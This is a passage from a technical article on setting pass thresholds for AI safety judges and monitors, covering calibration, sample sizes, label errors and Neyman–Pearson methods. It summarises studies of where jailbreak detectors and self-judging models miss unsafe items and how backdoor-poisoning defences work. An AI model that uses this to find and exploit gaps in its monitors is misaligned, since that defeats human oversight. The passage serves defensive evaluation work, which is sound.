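Rescaling the scores doesn't change which items pass if it keeps their order and the threshold is recomputed from the rescaled scores of labelled items. Suppose three items score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, and those below a threshold of 0.20 pass. Halving every score gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the threshold also halves, to 0.10, so the same two items pass. Temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant, also keeps the order. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, but it may lose some of the order because it can give several items the same value.

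*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) measured the effect of rescaling, although not on AI judges. It used a gate, a small classifier that decides whether a simple model can handle an input in place of an expensive one. An input is unsafe if the simple model's error would exceed the expensive model's by more than a set tolerance. The gate's threshold limits unsafe inputs to 20% of those passed to the simple model. The averages below cover 35 datasets at one tolerance. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies.

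| Further rescaling | Calibration error | Inputs passed | Unsafe share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 44.6% | 9.1% |
| Beta calibration | 0.060 | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.071 | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.048 | 39.8% | 7.2% |

Across three tolerances, rescaling cut the calibration error by a factor of two to four, but the share of inputs passed fell by only 0 to 4.8 percentage points. A perfect gate would have passed 74% of the inputs in the table. The real gate passed fewer because it ranked inputs poorly, scoring a random safe input as safer than a random unsafe one only 58% of the time.

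Temperature scaling should have changed nothing. The small drop suggests that the fitted rescaling altered the order in some datasets, perhaps because its slope was zero or negative where the gate ranked no better than chance.

Rescaling preserves a guarantee if the designer fits it on data outside the calibration set, as Uddin and colleagues did. But with the limit and δ both set at 10%, their measured unsafe share exceeded the limit in 7 of 34 cases (21%), more often than δ allows. They attribute this to thresholds that passed very few calibration items. Their search probably also contributed, since it starts from the loosest threshold and accepts the first one that passes the test, however many failed before it. Each test gives an unsafe threshold another chance to pass by luck, a problem that the strict-to-loose search in *Trust or Escalate* avoids.

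Calibration still matters for the cost rule for single items, which needs a true probability.

### The same AUC, opposite failures

Papers usually summarise ranking quality with the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC). It is the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that would violate a safety limit.

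Because AUC is an average, two judges can both have an AUC of 0.90 but make different ranking errors. Suppose Judge A scores 90% of unsafe items above every safe item, and the other 10% below every safe item. Judge B scores every unsafe item above 90% of the safe items and below the other 10%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Safe items passed with at most 5% false passes | 0% | 90% |
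| Unsafe items caught with at most 1% false blocks | 90% | 0% |

To hold false passes to 5%, Judge A's threshold must be set among the scores of its lowest-scoring unsafe items. No safe item scores that low, so none would pass, which makes Judge A useless for limiting unsafe approvals. Judge B is very good at it. Under a strict limit on false blocks, the reverse is true.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes real detectors that resemble Judge B. The researchers tested four methods that read a language model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, prompts written to get past the model's safety training. They used four language models and twelve families of attack. One family, SAA, adds an adversarial string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, the detector MTK had an AUC of 0.942 against SAA but caught only 11.4% of the attacks with a threshold set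 for 5% false blocks. On Llama-3, its AUC was 0.918 and it caught 0.2%.

Most of the Llama-2 attacks scored just under the threshold. When the measured false-block rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%. A designer who limits false passes instead of false blocks could therefore stop practically all of these attacks by blocking about 8% of harmless prompts. The scores are the same in both cases, so how useful they appear depends on which error the designer limits.

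Other detectors showed the same gap. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 pairings of detector and language model caught less than 20% of attacks in at least one family, despite an AUC of at least 0.85 on that family. With a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across families, although average AUCs reached 0.96. Detection can also be unstable when AUC is not. Over 50 random seeds, MTK's overall AUC on Mistral stayed fairly steady while its detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%.

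A low AUC can also be good enough. The gate that Uddin and colleagues tested passed 24% of inputs under the 20% limit with a median AUC of 0.57. With a stricter definition of "safe", the AUC was 0.70 and it passed nothing. The difference lies in how many inputs were unsafe. Rearranging the earlier formula for the unsafe share of passes, with the same f, b and π, shows that a limit of α requires

(1 − b) / f ≥ π(1 − α) / [(1 − π)α].

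The left side is how many times more likely a safe item is to pass than an unsafe one. With α at 20%, the required ratio is about 2 when 34% of inputs are unsafe, and 21 when 84% are. A gate needs to reach that ratio at only one threshold, so a mediocre ranking is enough if it is accurate among the items scored as safest. The most informative single figure for a safety judge is therefore its false-block rate at the chosen limit on false passes, measured separately for each kind of attack.

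### A judge that shares the generator's blind spots

No threshold can separate unsafe items from safe ones if the judge scores both as clearly safe. This is a particular risk when a model judges its own outputs. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

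In an adjusted regression, the odds of a mistaken verdict (its probability divided by the probability of a correct one) were 56.2 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.1 to 61.9. The unadjusted averages, with roughly one right answer in six rejected, give a ratio nearer 12. By either estimate, accepting a wrong answer, the error a safety judge most needs to avoid, was much more likely than rejecting a right one.

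A lenient judge would accept many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To separate leniency from shared weaknesses, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the judge had written the answer itself.

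The cause is uncertain. The models also tended to favour their own correct answers, but on average the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones, so a general bias towards their own style does not fully explain the pattern. When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time, so more votes from that model would mostly repeat the error.

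Narrower questions helped here too. In a method called MirageCheck, the model identifies a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then inspects the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This improved accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers, and reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 58.9% with the strongest existing method to a still high 39.5%.

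These ratios come from small models judging medical correctness, so they may not hold for safety verdicts or for stronger judges. They are still a reason to use a different model as the judge, and to calibrate it on unsafe outputs from the system it will review. If a designer set a 5% false-pass rate using other models' unsafe outputs, and the same odds ratios applied when the judge reviewed its own unsafe outputs, the actual false-pass rate would be between 11% and 31%.

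## Collecting the unsafe examples that set the threshold

The false-pass rate is the share of unsafe items that the judge passes, so designers can measure it only on unsafe items. Adding 10,000 safe items to the calibration set changes neither the estimate nor its margin of error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for a system prompt to turn a general-purpose LLM into a judge of incoming requests. The method uses only malicious requests to check whether a prompt meets the limit on missed attacks. It then uses benign requests to find which of the qualifying prompts lets the most of them through.

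Randomly sampling traffic is therefore an inefficient way to collect unsafe examples. In the example stream, where 0.5% of outputs are unsafe, labellers read 200 outputs on average to find one that is unsafe. A 5% limit needs at least 59 unsafe examples, so labellers would expect to read about 11,800 outputs. A sample of that size would still contain fewer than 59 unsafe examples nearly half the time, and a 95% chance of finding enough requires about 14,400 labels.

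### The smallest usable set

The minimum of 59 comes from the strictest threshold that the calibration set can support. The designer puts the pass threshold at the lowest risk score of any unsafe calibration item, so that none of them passes. Let q be the score below which a share α of all unsafe items fall. The threshold is too loose only if it lies above q, which happens only if every one of the n calibration items scored above q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent items the chance is (1 − α)^n. The designer needs this to be at most δ:

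(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives the same minimum for Neyman–Pearson classifiers that set a threshold on a score.

| Limit α | Unsafe items needed, δ = 5% | Unsafe items needed, δ = 1% | Random outputs to label for δ = 5%, at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 11,800 |
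| 1% | 299 | 459 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 599,000 |

With δ at 5%, the minimum number of unsafe items is close to 3/α. Making the limit α ten times stricter requires about ten times as many, while lowering δ from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more.

It is better to collect more than the minimum of 59 unsafe examples. With only 59, the lowest-scoring example sets the threshold, and the true false-pass rate at that threshold averages 1/60, or 1.7%. The judge therefore withholds approval from more safe items than a 5% limit requires. A larger set can support a looser threshold that passes a few of the unsafe examples in the set.

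Comparing several judges or prompts on the same set also raises the minimum number of unsafe examples, because it calls for a Bonferroni correction. Jawad and colleagues use this correction in the simpler of their two methods. With 20 candidates, it lowers δ for each from 5% to 0.25%, which raises the minimum for a 5% limit from 59 to 117.

Developers can also spoil a calibration set by reading its false passes and rewriting the prompt to fix them, because the new prompt will then do better on those items than on new ones. Jawad and colleagues' second method revises prompts based on their results, but it takes the examples of missed attacks from separate training data. It uses the protected set only through a procedure that returns limited answers and stops the search when its statistical budget runs out.

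### Where the examples come from

The formula assumes that the unsafe calibration items are independent draws from the unsafe items that the judge will evaluate in use. If the calibration items don't resemble those items, collecting more of the same kind won't help. For example, a designer could use three thousand jailbreak prompts to certify that the judge approves at most 0.1% of jailbreaks, and still not know how often it approves an agent's command to delete the wrong folder.

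Past incidents are real cases, but there are usually few of them, and how they were found affects the measured false-pass rate. If people noticed them because the judge passed them and harm followed, they overstate the rate. If they were found because the judge blocked them, the set contains no false passes and the measured rate is zero. Labelling only the outputs with high risk scores causes a similar problem, because it finds unsafe items quickly but leaves out the low-scoring ones that a pass threshold has to guard against.

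Red-teaming supplies more examples, and it can include attacks adapted to the judge. But the mix of attacks depends on what the testers tried, and it may contain few of the mistakes that a system makes without an attacker. Synthetic cases are the easiest to produce, since an LLM can write thousands, but they may share a style that the judge finds easy. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode had different results on real and synthetic cases. A sensible approach is to use incidents as a guide to what goes wrong, then add red-team and synthetic cases of the same kinds.

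The measured miss rate also depends on the proportion of each kind of example. The prompted Gemini classifier missed 8.6% of short attacks and 20.7% of attacks rewritten as stories. On a test set with nine short attacks for every story, its miss rate would be 9.8%, just inside a 10% limit. If attackers then used the two equally, the rate would be 14.7%.

A designer can avoid guessing the proportions by setting a threshold for each kind of unsafe example and requiring an item to meet all of them. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) does this for a system that certifies photographs as real. The defender produces images with each known generator and sets a threshold that at most 1% of that generator's images meet. An image must meet every threshold to be certified, so at most 1% of fakes are certified for any mixture of those generators. The defender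 can also make as many calibration images as the desired precision requires. The 1% limit doesn't cover fakes from generators missing from the list.

When a judge has one risk score, applying a separate threshold for each kind of unsafe item is the same as applying the lowest one. Each kind needs its own 59 examples for a 5% limit, so three kinds need 177. δ does not need to be divided among the kinds, because the lowest threshold can be too loose for some kind only if the threshold computed for the hardest kind was too loose.

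Designers should not rely on ordinary traffic to reveal that the unsafe items have changed. In a simulation in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a test that compares the distribution of recent scores with a reference detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of items came from the new source. If only 0.5% of outputs are unsafe, every attacker could switch methods and the share of items from the new source would still be far below 20%.

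### Near-duplicates

Red-teamers often write one attack and then vary it, and LLMs asked for synthetic cases tend to do the same. Suppose a set contains 300 unsafe items, ten variants each of 30 attacks. If the judge passes none of them and the items are independent, the set supports a limit of 1% with δ at 5%. If all ten variants of an attack always pass or fail together, the set contains only 30 independent observations, which support a limit of 9.5%.

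Most cases lie between these extremes. A common approximation for groups of equal size is

effective number = n / [1 + (g − 1)ρ],

where g is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts in the same group. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 items are worth about 55, which is too few for a 5% limit. This figure is useful for planning, but it does not carry the exact guarantee. For that, the designer can pick one variant from each group at random and count groups. A stricter alternative is to represent each group by its lowest-scoring variant, which suits an attacker who tries several wordings.

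Related items also have to stay in the same part of any data split. If one variant is used to write the judge's prompt and another to set the threshold, the second is no longer a fair test. *IDEA* (2026), which detects backdoors in agents that operate graphical interfaces, splits its data by application, so no app appears in two parts. *PROVISO* (2026), a security method for LLM agents, reports 1,650 software packages in 1,500 source groups and keeps each group together when it divides the data. A report on a safety judge should likewise give the number of unsafe items and the number of groups they form.

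### Safe items labelled unsafe

Suppose 5% of the items labelled unsafe are actually safe, and at some threshold the judge passes 1% of truly unsafe items and 80% of safe ones. The measured false-pass rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or 4.95%. A designer with a 5% limit would stop near this threshold, although the true rate is only 1% and a looser threshold would avoid rejecting many safe items. Mislabelled safe items raise the measured rate whenever the judge passes safe items more often than unsafe ones.

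Yao and colleagues correct for it by estimating the gap between the measured rate and the true one. Write u for the share of items labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and v for the share of items labelled safe that are really unsafe. The gap at any threshold is

(1 − u) / (u − v) × (pass rate of items labelled safe − pass rate of items labelled unsafe).

If 5% of each labelled group belongs in the other, the first factor is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. In the example, the judge passes 76.05% of the items labelled safe, so the gap is (76.05 − 4.95)/18, or 3.95 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4.95% gives the true rate of 1%.

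The algorithm divides the items labelled unsafe into three parts. It uses the first to help train the classifier that gives the scores, the second to supply candidate thresholds, and the third, together with some of the items labelled safe, to estimate the gap. For each candidate, it computes an upper bound on the measured rate at confidence 1 − δ and subtracts the estimated gap. It then uses the loosest threshold for which the result is at most α. The minimum of 59 applies to the part that supplies the thresholds, so with three equal parts the designer needs 177 items labelled unsafe.

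Yao and colleagues' method does not require exact values of u and v, but the user must not overstate the labelling errors. The table shows a simulation in which 5% of the labels in each group were wrong and α and δ were both 10%. The researchers repeated it 1,000 times with 200 and with 2,000 labelled items in each class.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Runs over the limit, 200 items | Runs over the limit, 2,000 items | False-block rate, 2,000 items |
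|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| Errors ignored | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |

Assuming a labelling error rate of 7% breaks the guarantee. More data makes this worse, because the safety margin for sampling error shrinks while the excess correction stays the same. An unbiased estimate of the error rate is not good enough either, because it will be too high about half the time. Assuming 3% keeps the guarantee and still avoids more than half of the false blocks that the full correction would avoid.

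The method also worked on a set of 4,601 emails, where the error to limit was classifying genuine email as spam. With random forests as the classifier, correcting for the wrong labels cut the rate of missed spam from 15.2% to 12.0%, and 8% of runs exceeded the limit on misclassified genuine email, within the permitted 10%. But Yao and colleagues created the wrong labels themselves by flipping labels at random, with one probability for each class. Their theory assumes that label errors depend only on an item's true class.

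Human labellers are more likely to err on borderline items, which can make the correction unsafe. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the items labelled safe, but only 20% of the safe items that people wrongly labelled unsafe. At a threshold where the true false-pass rate is 5%, the measured rate is 5.75%. The formula subtracts 4.1 points and leaves 1.6%, so the algorithm would loosen a threshold that is already at the limit. Without evidence that the errors are random, it is safer to accept the stricter threshold or have people check the labels again.

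Rechecking labels can bias the judge's result. A team will want to recheck the lowest-scoring unsafe items because they affect the threshold most, and each one it relabels as safe improves the result. Reviewers should see these items mixed with others and without the judge's scores.

### Unsafe items that labellers miss

The opposite mistake, labelling an unsafe item as safe, removes the item from the calculation. If labellers missed unsafe items at random, the calibration set would just be smaller. But if they overlook the same subtle cases as the judge, the measured false-pass rate will be too low. Suppose labellers find 900 of 1,000 unsafe items, and the judge passes 18 of those and 30 of the 100 that the labellers missed. The measured false-pass rate is 2%, but the true rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. The correction of Yao and colleagues does not help here, because it assumes that the missed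 items are typical of their class.

In general, if labellers miss a share h of unsafe items,

true rate = (1 − h) × (rate on the items they found) + h × (rate on the items they missed).

In the worst case, the judge passes everything the labellers missed, which would make the true rate in the example 11.8%. A team can estimate h by mixing known unsafe items from red-teamers into the labellers' ordinary work. Using an LLM as the labeller makes the problem more likely if it shares the judge's blind spots.

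Labellers will also disagree. Dropping the disputed items leaves the easier cases and makes the judge look better. For a limit on unsafe approvals, a reasonable default is to count an item as unsafe if any trained labeller calls it unsafe and an expert reviewer does not overrule them. The team should set this rule before it sees the judge's scores, then report the unsafe approval rate with and without the disputed items. If the judge passes 2 of 100 agreed unsafe items and 8 of 20 disputed ones, the rate is 2% without the disputed items and 8.3% with them. Such a large difference suggests that the policy needs a clearer definition of "unsafe".

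### Calibrating without unsafe examples

A designer who has no unsafe examples can set a threshold from safe ones, but this limits only false blocks. *OSCS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) aims to limit unsafe approvals without any known malicious examples, by using the incoming stream as well as safe examples. If the designer knows how safe items score and how the whole stream scores, the scores that safe items don't explain presumably come from unsafe items.

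The same team sets out the calculation for a fixed batch of inputs in a related method, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, test on backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a rare word, later makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. *SAFER* has four steps:

1. Score a set of known clean inputs and the incoming batch, and estimate how densely each set of scores is packed around any value s.
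2. Estimate what share of the batch is clean. About a tenth of clean inputs should look cleaner than 90% of the known clean set, so the method counts the batch inputs that do and multiplies by ten.
3. Compute each input's probability of being clean: the clean share times the clean density at s, divided by the batch density at s.
4. Accept inputs from the most probably clean downwards, for as long as the average probability of being unsafe among those accepted is at most α.

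If four inputs have a 1%, 3%, 8% and 20% chance of being unsafe, their average is 8%, so all four pass a 10% limit on the average. *OSCS* decides on each input as it arrives, and updates its density estimate recursively with each new score instead of recalculating it from the whole stream.

Both papers describe the result as control of the "false acceptance rate", which usually means P(pass | unsafe). *SAFER* defines it that way in words in its introduction, but its formula divides the accepted unsafe inputs by all accepted inputs, which gives P(unsafe | pass). *OSCS* selects inputs by their estimated "local false discovery rate", the chance that an input with a given score is unsafe. Averaging this chance over the accepted inputs also gives P(unsafe | pass), so the limit in *OSCS* applies to the share of passed inputs that are unsafe.

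The results confirm this reading for *SAFER*. With 20% of inputs poisoned, one older defence accepted 99.9% of the clean inputs and had a reported false acceptance rate of 20.0%, the same as a filter that accepts everything. In one test on toxic content, *SAFER* had a reported rate of 9.9% and accepted 96.9% of the clean inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would therefore accept about 775 of the 800 clean ones and 85 of the 200 poisoned ones. That is a false-pass rate of about 43%, even though the method met its 10% limit.

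The guarantee is also weaker than one from labelled unsafe items. It keeps the unsafe share below α plus an excess that shrinks as the sets grow. Halving that excess takes roughly 16 times as much data, even under the smoothest densities the theory considers. The guarantee gives no failure probability δ for a particular sample. Hu and colleagues report results for 48 combinations of model, dataset, attack and score with a 10% limit. The average over ten runs exceeded the limit in 13 of them, by at most 1.7 percentage points. The *OSCS* code covers the same three datasets and four backdoor attacks, with streams of 20,000 inputs, and the paper reports reliable control on these attacks and on jailbreaks.

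*SAFER*'s theory assumes that no poisoned input looks as clean as the cleanest-looking tenth of clean inputs. A safety judge with a blind spot breaks this assumption, because it gives some unsafe items its lowest risk scores. *SAFER* would count those items as clean and pass them first. The known clean inputs also have to match the clean traffic. In *SpecGuard* (2026), another backdoor detector, the average signal on clean inputs ranged from about 0.68 for summarising articles to 0.83 for mathematics problems. A method calibrated on one of these tasks could mistake clean inputs from the other for an attack.

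The low prevalence of unsafe items is probably the biggest obstacle for a safety judge. *SAFER*'s tests used batches in which 20% to 60% of inputs were poisoned. With 20,000 items, its estimate of the clean share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, four times the 0.5% unsafe share of the example stream. In principle, the designer could use the same density estimates to calculate P(pass | unsafe) by dividing the expected number of unsafe items among the passes by the expected number in the stream. At 0.5% prevalence, however, the estimate of the number in the stream would be mostly noise.

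## Setting the pass threshold

A designer who has risk scores for a set of unsafe items must still choose a pass threshold. The goal in Neyman–Pearson classification is to minimize the false-block rate while keeping the false-pass rate at or below α. In the basic problem, the judge cannot abstain, so it blocks every item it does not pass.

### The best rule for a given limit

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the problem in 1933 for someone who knows exactly how often each kind of item occurs among safe items and among unsafe ones. Their lemma ranks items by the ratio of these two frequencies. The best rule passes the items with the highest ratio first and works downwards until its passes include a share α of all unsafe items. Suppose a judge can distinguish four kinds of output:

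| Kind of output | Share of safe items | Share of unsafe items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| B | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| C | 8% | 15% | 0.53 |
| D | 2% | 80% | 0.025 |

With α at 5%, the best rule passes A and B, which together contain 90% of the safe items. Replacing part of B with part of C would pass fewer safe items for the same number of unsafe ones. If α were 3%, the best rule would pass all of A and a random third of B.

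This calculation doesn't depend on the prevalence, π, but the rule that minimises the total number of errors does. That rule passes an item whenever its ratio is above π/(1 − π), which is about 0.005 at a prevalence of 0.5%. It would therefore pass all four kinds of item, even D, which contains 80% of the unsafe items.

In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used this property to find posts about real strikes on the Chinese platform Weibo. Censors delete many of these posts, so they make up a smaller share of the posts that remain than of all the posts people wrote. Five ordinary classifiers missed 67% to 100% of the strike posts, while versions of the same classifiers with a 20% limit on misses missed 15% to 20%. The argument assumes that censors delete strike posts at random. If they delete the most explicit ones first,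 the remaining strike posts are not typical, and a limit computed from them may not hold for the deleted ones.

The true frequencies are unknown for a real judge, so the risk score has to replace the ratio. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* that any score that ranks items in the same order as the ratio gives the same rule. A judge that ranks items badly will block more safe items than necessary, but the limit on false passes can still hold because it depends only on where the threshold falls among the scores of unsafe items.

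### Why matching the observed rate fails

The obvious method is to raise the threshold until 5% of the unsafe calibration items fall below it. Tong, Feng and Li tested this in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). They drew 1,000 items, about half from each class. The scores in each class followed a bell curve, and the centres of the two curves were two standard deviations apart. They chose the loosest threshold with an observed error of at most 5% on the class they wanted to protect.

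They repeated this with 1,000 datasets. Since they had chosen the curves themselves, they could calculate the true error rate of every threshold. Only about half of the thresholds met the 5% limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

A designer who sets the pass threshold so that the observed rate of unsafe approvals equals the limit leaves no margin for error. The observed rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it, so the true rate will exceed the limit about half the time. More data makes the typical excess smaller but not less frequent.

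### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues proposed what they call an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any method that produces a score. For a safety judge, the protected class is the unsafe items, and the dangerous ones are those with the lowest risk scores:

1. Fix the judge, including its prompt and the way it produces scores.
2. Score n unsafe items that played no part in building the judge, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
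3. For each position k in the sorted list, compute v(k) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1). This is the chance of at most k − 1 successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α.
4. Choose the largest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.
5. Pass a new item only if it scores below the k-th lowest unsafe score.

If no k qualifies, the set has too few unsafe items for the limit. When α and δ are both 5%, at least 59 are needed. The designer uses safe items only afterwards, to measure the false-block rate.

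The proof extends the argument for the smallest usable set. Let q again be the score below which a share α of all unsafe items fall. The threshold is too loose only if it lies above q. Since the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, this happens only if at most k − 1 of the n calibration items scored below q. Each item does so with probability α, so the chance that the threshold is too loose is

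v(k) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. With k = 1, this is (1 − α)^n, the formula behind the minimum of 59.

The proof assumes independent draws, as the minimum sample size does, but makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the judge is. The choice of k depends only on n, α and δ, so the designer can compute it before seeing any scores. The search over k therefore needs no correction for multiple tests, while a search over several prompts does.

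With 500 unsafe items and α at 5%, the calculation gives:

| Unsafe items below the threshold | Observed false-pass rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 17 | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 24 | 4.8% | 47.1% |
| 25 | 5.0% | 55.3% |

With δ at 5%, at most 16 unsafe items may fall below the threshold, so k = 17 and the threshold is the 17th lowest score. The bottom row shows the obvious method, and its 55% matches the simulation, which also had about 500 protected items.

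The margin makes the judge block more safe items. With the bell curves from the simulation, a designer who knew the true distributions could meet the 5% limit while blocking 36% of safe items. With 500 unsafe calibration items, the true false-pass rate averages 3.4% (17/501), and at that rate the judge blocks about 43% of safe items. With only 59, the rate averages 1.7% and the judge blocks about 55%. In this example, collecting 441 more unsafe items would let the judge pass about 12 more of every 100 safe items.

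A designer who trains a verifier has to divide the unsafe examples between training it and setting the threshold. Tong and colleagues split them randomly in half. In their simulations, training on several random splits and taking a majority vote lowered the other error (here, rejecting safe examples) and made it more stable, but their proof covers only a single split. A general-purpose LLM with a fixed prompt needs no training, so the designer can use all the unsafe examples to set the threshold.

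The same calculation can also start from a threshold and give a limit on the error. For each possible threshold, Tong and colleagues compute the highest plausible false-pass rate and a range for the other error, and plot the two together. They tried this on data about state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 records came before a killing. To keep false alarms to at most 40% with their best classifier, a user would have to accept a limit of 20% on missed killings, with only 90% confidence that the limit holds. The plot shows what a judge can achieve, but each bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so someone who uses the plot to pick a threshold should confirm it on new unsafe items.

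### A limit that holds only on average

Conformal risk control limits the false-pass rate only on average over possible calibration sets, as *SCOPE* does for wrong verdicts. The rule for unsafe items is

(unsafe items below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the scores have no ties, a new unsafe item is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when it is sorted in with the n calibration items. It therefore falls below the k-th lowest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). With 500 calibration items and α at 5%, the largest permitted k is 25, because 25/501 is 4.99%. This rule allows 24 unsafe calibration items below the threshold, compared with 16 under the umbrella algorithm.

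| Unsafe items | Allowed below the threshold, umbrella algorithm | Average true rate | Allowed below the threshold, average guarantee | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 2 | 43% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 9 | 45% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 24 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 49 | 48% |

The third column describes thresholds from the umbrella algorithm, and the last describes those from the average guarantee. The average guarantee does little better than the obvious method, which allows 25 items out of 500. Liu and colleagues also put the chance of exceeding the limit at around 50%, which they consider too high when one type of error is much worse than the other.

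The size of the excess also matters. With 500 items, a threshold from the average guarantee has a 5% chance of a true rate above about 6.7%. Some designers could accept that, particularly if they recalibrate every week with new examples, because weeks with high and low rates then roughly cancel out. The average guarantee also works with as few as 19 unsafe items at a 5% limit, so a team can use it while collecting more.

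The umbrella algorithm is the better choice when a team calibrates once and then deploys, or when the harm would be irreversible. With several thousand unsafe items, the two methods give similar thresholds, so the team has little reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

### Tied scores

The derivation of v(k) assumed that no scores were tied, but many judges give only a few distinct scores. The umbrella algorithm remains valid if the judge passes only items that score strictly below the threshold. The true risk of exceeding the limit is then at most v(k).

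Suppose 9 of 500 unsafe items score 0, another 12 score 0.05, and the rest score higher. The 17th lowest score is 0.05, so the judge may pass only items that score 0. This uses 9 of the 16 permitted misses. If the judge also passed items that score 0.05, it would pass 21 unsafe items, and the chance of exceeding the 5% limit would rise to 24%.

An experiment by Bista and colleagues suggests that such details can matter more than sampling error. Their *ConformalGuard* limits false blocks instead of false passes, using the average guarantee on 2,000 legitimate emails. They compared it with an ordinary threshold, chosen so that at most 1% of legitimate emails in a separate validation set triggered an intervention. The table shows the results on new emails.

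| Model | Distinct scores | False blocks, ordinary | False blocks, conformal | Unwanted emails caught, ordinary | Unwanted emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With the ordinary threshold, Claude had four times the intended rate of false blocks. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for Claude or GPT-4o, because neither method can separate emails with the same score.

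Sampling error might explain GPT-4o's 1.5%, but not Claude's 4.0%. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about half a percentage point. More likely, the ordinary threshold fell on a score shared by a group of emails, and the rule blocked them all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary thresholds can overshoot badly when scores are coarse, but weaker evidence about the sampling problem that Tong and colleagues simulated. With BERT's much finer scores, the two methods differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

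Bista and colleagues also found that the false-block rate varies more when the calibration set is small. They recalibrated BERT with different subsets of 100 legitimate emails. The rate averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 points, so some subsets gave rates well above the 1% limit. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

A designer can reduce ties by averaging the judge's scores over several runs. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, a single run produced 33 distinct scores and caught 28.5% of unwanted emails under the 1% limit. Averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2%. The false-block rate was 0.5% in both cases.

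A judge can also break ties at random, so that only some of the items with a tied score pass. The best rule in the lemma does this when it passes a third of B. Random tie-breaking raised GPT-4o's catch from 56.4% to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw. This is a poor choice for a safety judge, because someone could submit the same harmful text repeatedly until it passed.

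### Judges that give only a verdict

Some judges give no score. Jawad and colleagues note that the Claude API does not return token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A designer who has only verdicts can still test whether a fixed judge meets the limit.

Jawad and colleagues count the unsafe items that the judge passes and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate, as *Trust or Escalate* does for disagreements. The judge qualifies if the bound is at most α. The calculation uses the same binomial probabilities as the umbrella algorithm, so a judge tested on 500 unsafe items again qualifies for a 5% limit if it misses at most 16.

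If the judge misses 17 unsafe items, the designer has to change its prompt and test again, preferably on new items. When the designer compares 20 prompts on the same 500 items, the Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted number of misses from 16 to 11. In tests on four datasets covering attacks hidden in prompts and leaks of confidential information, prompts chosen this way kept the missed-attack rate on new data within the target.

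### One threshold for a whole conversation

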